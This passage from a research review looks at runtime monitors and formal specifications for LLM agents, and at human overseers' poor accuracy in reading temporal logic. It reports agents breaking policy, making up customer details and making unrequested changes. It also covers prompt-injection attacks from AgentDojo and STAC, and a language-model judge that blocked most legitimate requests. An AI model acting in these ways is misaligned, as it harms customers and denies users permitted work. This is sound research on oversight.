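*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, reached a much bleaker conclusion about blocking. It covered 2,970 episodes on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using two small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some configurations, the same model also acted as planner and verifier. The verifier was prompted to judge whether a proposed call was acceptable, with no formal rules. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through.

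In the best case, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94 percent of the calls that broke the policy. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and successfully. This table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier knew the policy:

| Language model and domain | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier |
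|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, so the verifier was not the cause. Runs with the verifier used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes).

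The 94 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If the verifier had stopped nearly all the violations that the researchers later counted, unsafe successes in retail should have fallen sharply, but they hardly changed. Most of the violations there involved customer or order details that the agent had made up. The verifier probably missed many of these because it checked the text of a request and did not trace where each value came from.

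Dantas and colleagues call the gap between blocked actions and safe outcomes the most consequential finding in their review, but they warn that it comes from this one study and needs replication. They also consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

### Why the two studies differ

Soteria's results come from closely related airline and retail tasks, so the subject matter explains little of the difference. The language models probably explain more. Even with no guardrail, those in He and colleagues' study completed 28 to 52 percent of airline tasks without a violation. The two smaller models almost never did, so a verifier had few competent attempts to correct.

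The studies also counted different things as violations. Sah and colleagues counted any irreversible change an agent made without first summarising it and getting the customer's explicit agreement. Soteria's airline and retail formulas contain no such rule, presumably because a customer's agreement isn't a tool call.

A single rule can greatly change an agent's score. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* measured the share of τ²-bench tasks that an agent completed without a violation in all four recorded attempts. Claude 3.7 scored zero in all three domains. Nearly all its otherwise successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores rose to 59, 26 and 19 percent. A score near zero may therefore reflect one minor habit or many serious mistakes, so an overseer needs to see which rules the agent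 broke.

Recovery guidance is another likely reason. After a block, Soteria's agent gets the name of the missing step and a flowchart of the remaining steps. The agents in Sah and colleagues' study received a written criticism but no verified way to proceed, and in nearly 85 percent of interventions they failed to find a safe alternative. More attempts would hardly have helped, because only 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row, and the reason for rejection was the same each time. Some of the evidence on recovery is thin, since GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate of zero after safety rejections in retail is based on three cases.

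No experiment has varied these factors separately. Running Soteria's monitor on the two small language models, with and without its plans, would show how much each factor matters.

### Monitors that work without a plan

Other experiments suggest that a capable agent can often recover without a verified plan. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* also describes a live monitor called ContrAgent. People or a language model write each rule in *temporal logic*, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each call, the monitor computes what the agent must still do to satisfy the rule. It blocks any proposed call that would make the rule impossible to satisfy and, where possible, names the step that should come first.

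The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden ones that it refuses. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No written procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
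| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge was about as safe as the formal monitor but blocked most legitimate requests. With a weaker language model, ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98 percent, but its success fell to 68 percent. This supports the idea that whether an agent keeps the rules depends on the monitor, and whether it completes the task depends on the language model. In healthcare, for example, some agents received a block message and permission to try again but did not retry.

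The researchers built the contracts from the structured rules that SOPBench supplies for its procedures. Translating an ordinary company policy into contracts would leave more room for mistakes.

Blocking doesn't help every language model. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, gave seven models artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls in a prescribed pattern, and scored each run from 0 to 1 by how well it followed the procedure. One setting blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average score for five of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 0.60 to 0.87. The other two, which already scored well, did slightly worse.

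A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.53 under this setting, lower than with no enforcement. Ending the run early also prevents the agent from correcting itself later.

Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping partway can cause harm if it leaves a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then blocks the replacement booking. Each decision follows the rules, but the customer has no flight. This is the best argument for checking the whole plan first, though Soteria's results don't measure the benefit. The specification would need a property requiring a replacement to follow every such cancellation. The plan would also need a safe response if the booking fails, because no plan check can guarantee that a seat will still be available.

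### What the monitor can see

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the trace contains the facts the rule mentions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through an existing temporal-logic monitor. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money.

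The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the recorded attacks in STAC, where a series of harmless-looking steps ends in a harmful one. They also flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can mislead an agent. But they also flagged 29.3 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary runs. The logs contained almost no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged almost every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules would have interrupted 79 percent of legitimate runs.

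Kekatos and colleagues got better results by replacing the general payment rule with a more specific one, which flagged a payment only if the recipient did not appear in earlier account records. The new rule raised false alarms in 24 percent of ordinary banking runs, down from 44 percent, though detection also fell, from 79 to 70 percent.

An attacker may also be able to influence the history the monitor relies on. In these tests, requiring each value to come from a look-up the agent had actually made solved this problem without losing any detections. Soteria's formulas and contracts likewise depend on accurate tool results and records.

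In the replays, a monitor rule fired before the final harmful call in about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 18 percent. The replays show only which runs the monitor would have flagged, since nobody tested how the agents would have responded to a block.

Missing information can also make a safeguard reject legitimate requests. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 τ²-bench episodes. In 11.1 percent of all the episodes without safeguards, the agent made a change although the task called for none. Adding a language-model verifier, a chance to correct mistakes and a way to stop the run did not significantly reduce this. In two cases that Im traced in detail, the verifier rejected valid requests because it had received a shortened record. One record omitted the status of an order, and the other omitted the step that confirmed the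 customer's identity.

Im also compared ways of judging the finished episodes. A language-model judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it read an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2 percent of episodes. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. The judge passed all 11, and at least ten when it had the complete transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When it was given the written policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the reviewers considered entirely correct.

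A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the database recorded one. It can't check whether an expected change was the right one, and somebody has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. Even so, counting unexpected database changes is a more reliable way for an overseer to check whether a monitor is working than having a language model read the conversations.

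## Whether people can review the model

A runtime monitor enforces whatever rules it receives, so somebody has to judge whether those rules are right. The argument for having people do this is that they only have to do it once. When an overseer approves `SomeVerified` and the rule that protects it, that single decision covers every later deletion. Otherwise, the overseer has to look into each snapshot's history before approving its deletion, and will probably be less attentive by the hundredth. If reviewing the definition and rule takes an hour and judging one deletion takes a minute, the review saves time after 60 deletions. Soteria's 24 airline formulas likewise applied to all 50 airline tasks.

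Reuse also multiplies mistakes. An overseer who wrongly approves a property may lose a snapshot every week until somebody notices, instead of the one snapshot that a wrongly approved deletion might lose.

The argument assumes that readers can work out what a formula allows an agent to do, including things they would never want. It also assumes that readers can tell when they haven't understood a formula, and will then ask for help instead of approving it. Experiments on both assumptions have had discouraging results.

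### The capture-the-flag experiment

The most direct test comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red robots, which never move. Each specification was a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the constraints would win.

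Suppose the constraints require a blue robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay two squares away from any red robot. A robot that reaches the flag and stops there obeys both constraints without bringing the flag home, even though the constraints sound like a winning plan.

The participants first learned the rules and the notation, and did practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. They had three choices:

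- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because it permits a plan that loses.

The constraints appeared as a raw formula, an indented text with words in place of the symbols, or a decision tree. The participants earned a fixed $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

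The participants did lean towards calling specifications valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. An overseer who did the same would approve specifications that also permit losing plans.

Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the subject well were very confident in both their right and wrong answers, so an expert's certainty is weak evidence that a specification is sound.

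The format had no detectable effect on accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Since the text version replaced every symbol with words, unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation. The number of symbols, which ranged from 17 to 49, had no significant effect either.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three cited relevant social science, but none tested the claim on people.

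### How far this carries over to an overseer

The participants had no model checker, example runs or counterexamples. Winning had an exact definition, so a checker could in principle have answered every question in the experiment. The participants did by hand what an agent's overseer would leave to a program.

The overseer instead has to decide whether the properties cover everything that matters. The experiment didn't test this, because the participants already knew what counted as winning. But noticing a missing property takes much the same skill, since the reader has to imagine bad behaviour that obeys every rule. A reader who overlooks the robot that stops at the flag may also overlook the three-year-old snapshot that satisfies `SomeVerified`.

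In other respects, the overseer is better placed than the experiment's participants. `SomeVerified` is one line, far shorter than most of the formulas in the experiment, although the actions behind it take a few dozen lines. A database administrator knows how backups go wrong, whereas the participants were new to the game and most had little or no training in formal methods. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots.

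### Making readers produce examples

A second experiment from the same laboratory tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent. One group just read the specifications. Before answering, the other two had to draw routes on the grid that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, a runtime monitor rejected any route that broke the constraints.

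| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The researchers could have missed a modest benefit, because each group had only 13 to 15 people after they excluded those who gave up or took part in a separate think-aloud test. Even so, 67 percent accuracy is far too low for approving an agent's access to a company's backups.

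Drawing a few good routes may even have misled some people into thinking there were no bad ones. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the constraints. But when a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed it.

One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or having software present them. A model checker already presents such cases once somebody has stated what counts as a bad outcome.

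### Readers of Z, temporal logic and Alloy

Earlier studies tested people with some training and got seemingly better results. Siu and colleagues summarise two sets of experiments on the specification language Z. In one, students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, logical implications 79 percent and incomplete operations 63 percent. Accuracy fell when questions required more than recognising a symbol.

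In the other, by Rick Vinter and colleagues, computer scientists who knew Z often reasoned about formulas as they would about everyday language, especially when the formulas mentioned real things. The same mistake could easily happen with a word like "verified". A reader may assume it means that somebody restored the whole database and opened it, but in the domain model it means only that the `Verify` action took place.

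*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, which has no time limits. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students in the table below used Electrum, which adds temporal operators to Alloy.

| Participants | Errors reading formulas | Errors writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
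| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year | 24% | 47% |

A common reading mistake was to supply an "always" that wasn't there. In this logic, a formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state. Suppose an agent wrote the snapshot property in Alloy as follows:

```alloy
assert SomeVerified { some Verified }   -- "always" is missing
```

This requires a verified snapshot only at the start, which the specification already guarantees. The check would pass even with two deleters and the faulty rule, and a reader who assumed the "always" was there would not notice the mistake.

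Half of the 57 students also misunderstood "until". The formula "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but they thought x could hold forever instead. Someone with this misconception might not realise that "keep the old snapshot until the new one is verified" requires the system to verify the new one.

These error rates are lower than those in the capture-the-flag experiment partly because the questions were easier. Participants had to explain a short formula rather than work out everything a set of formulas permits. Greenman and colleagues also asked whether particular runs satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that people did better than the participants in their own experiment, but again had more trouble when the correct answer was "no".

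Templates may help with some rules. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 people wrote rules in three notations. They made fewer mistakes overall with ready-made patterns for common requirements than with raw temporal logic. A rule that a check must come before a deletion fits such a pattern well. The experiment tested how well people write rules, so it is weaker evidence of whether an overseer would notice a wrong one.

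### Showing people examples

An overseer could look at example runs instead of formulas. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can infer a specification's rules from examples. They recruited 848 people online and showed each of them about a dozen diagrams, but not the Alloy specification that the diagrams came from. One specification described imaginary blobs with strict rules about who may sing to whom during a meal.

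Some participants saw only examples that the specification allowed. Others also saw labelled examples that broke exactly one rule. If the rules are C₁ to Cₙ, an example that breaks only rule Cᵢ satisfies

C₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cᵢ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

For two simple specifications, people who had seen such rule-breaking examples tended to be better at judging new ones. For a more complicated specification about a spaceship's route, seeing the examples made no significant difference. It also didn't significantly affect how well people picked the true rules from a list for any of the three specifications.

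For the company's backup policy, a program could generate one run that only the age limit forbids and another that only the consent rule forbids. These would show the overseer what each rule contributes, but they can't expose a missing rule. To find a missing rule, the overseer has to see a permitted run and recognise it as bad. The choice of runs therefore matters, because people don't look at many. In a course that Dyer and colleagues monitored, students who viewed more than one example after running a specification typically stopped at about five.

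The way software draws the examples also affects how well people understand them. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) describes a tool that adds simple layout rules to Alloy's diagrams, such as placing the cells of a board in a grid. In one test, 38 people answered 63 percent of questions correctly with these diagrams and 48 percent with Alloy's standard ones. In another, 40 people looked at noughts-and-crosses boards and faces, some of which were malformed. Excluding the few who were unsure, 71 percent of people using the new diagrams spotted the malformed example and explained what was wrong, compared with 43 percent of those using the standard ones.

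The advantage may be smaller for a database than for a face, because everyone knows what a face should look like. Custom diagrams can also hide faults. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in which philosophers share forks, an expert's drawing of a faulty example left out an extra fork, so the example looked normal. If an agent designs the diagrams, the overseer should also be able to see the standard version.

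### Showing people counterexamples

People may draw the wrong lesson from a counterexample, even though it seems easier to judge because the checker has already found something wrong. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues studied students who had just used Alloy to write a scheme that frees computer memory once nothing refers to it. The scheme fails when objects refer to one another in a loop, and the students had to write a constraint that ruled out all loops.

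One group of 35 students saw only the smallest counterexamples, in which an object refers to itself, and 28 of them switched back to Alloy's ordinary output. Of the seven who did not switch, three ruled out every loop and three ruled out only self-reference. The largest counterexamples worked no better. Only two of the 15 students who kept using them found the right constraint.

TLC reports one of the shortest violations, so it could mislead an overseer in the same way. Rerunning the checker after the repair should reveal a fix that is too narrow, if the bounds allow a longer loop.

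*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested plain explanations of counterexamples with 13 engineers at Bosch. The explanations named the faulty component and the requirement it broke, and highlighted the relevant steps. Most of the engineers said they understood these explanations better and faster than the model checker's raw output. The study had no control group and relied mainly on the engineers' own impressions.

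Such impressions can be wrong. Siu's participants preferred the text format but did no better with it. *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022) reports a similar mismatch for database queries. People found more errors when the examples used conditions, such as "any price above 10", than when they used specific values, yet many preferred the specific values. A company should test its review screens by planting faults and counting how many of them people find, instead of asking which screen they like.

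### Policy tables and translations into English

It seems no one has tested the policy-to-formula tables in Soteria and similar systems in this way. The tables let the overseer start from a sentence in the company's own policy, but someone still has to judge whether the formula matches the sentence.

That judgement often involves interpretation as well as logic. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) discusses a German traffic rule that drivers who change lanes to overtake must not endanger the road users behind them. The researchers who formalised the rule had to choose an exact meaning for "endanger". A useful table would flag such choices. For the snapshots, it could note that "verified" means the whole database was restored successfully, and include a request for the overseer to confirm that definition.

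Researchers have only partly tested translating formulas back into ordinary language. The text format in the capture-the-flag experiment followed the formula piece by piece, and it didn't help. A freer paraphrase might work better, but it might also hide a mistake. A literal translation can be just as unhelpful. For example, "the light is red until it is green" leaves unclear whether the light must ever turn green.

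A more promising idea is to ask about runs on which two readings disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that lists every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the answers so far. It picks two, finds a run that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks whether that run is acceptable. The answer eliminates at least one formula. In the paper's example, a robot picks up an object, picks up another, and then makes a delivery. Rejecting this run means that each pickup needs its own delivery before the next pickup.

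The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, and needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial labelled runs. An agent could ask its overseer a similar question about backups: "I check that B is verified, the nightly job deletes B, and then I delete A. Is that acceptable?" If the overseer said no, the agent would learn that a rule requiring only an earlier check is too weak.

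Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher that always labelled runs correctly. A person would sometimes make a mistake, and a single wrong answer would remove the intended formula from the list. The approach also needs the relevant facts in each run, so it can't reveal that age matters if the runs don't mention age.

### If the agent does the writing

Even an overseer who reads specifications well may gain less than someone who writes them, because much of the benefit that engineers report comes from the thinking that writing requires. The endless loop in MongoDB's merging rules was discovered while an engineer was translating them into TLA+. Microsoft's team found one of its protocol bugs by comparing the specification with the code by hand. Anyone who writes the snapshot specification has to decide whether a deleter looks and deletes in one step. An overseer who receives the finished specification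 may never consider that question, and the bias towards answering "valid" suggests that many would agree with what they read.

Jackson, whom Dyer and colleagues quote, writes that exploring examples "keeps you honest" by helping you check that your text means what you think it means. This works for an author, who can compare the examples with what they had in mind, but a reviewer who has not yet thought about the problem has nothing to compare them with. The risk is greatest in a process like the one in the Alloy field report, where agents write every specification and people review the evidence at the end.

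People can let a language model write the formulas and still choose the properties those formulas should express, preferably before seeing the agent's draft. Participants in Greenman and colleagues' study made about twice as many mistakes when writing formulas as when reading them, so the language model would take over the more error-prone task. An overseer might write in plain English that the company must never lose all its backups from the past week, then ask which formula rules that out.

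People can also ask questions about the domain model, such as who else can delete snapshots, what happens if a restore fails halfway, and whether any snapshot depends on another. The agent can answer each question with a run of the model or point out that the model doesn't cover it.

This reply is good but incomplete. The overseer can ask only about problems they think of, and Amazon's engineers found that people run out of ideas too soon. Writing a specification also forces the writer to make decisions that nobody thought to ask about. No experiment seems to have compared overseers who wrote a specification with overseers who only reviewed one, so the size of the loss from only reviewing is unknown. A company could limit this loss by having an engineer write the first version of its shared database description, with a language model helping on syntax.
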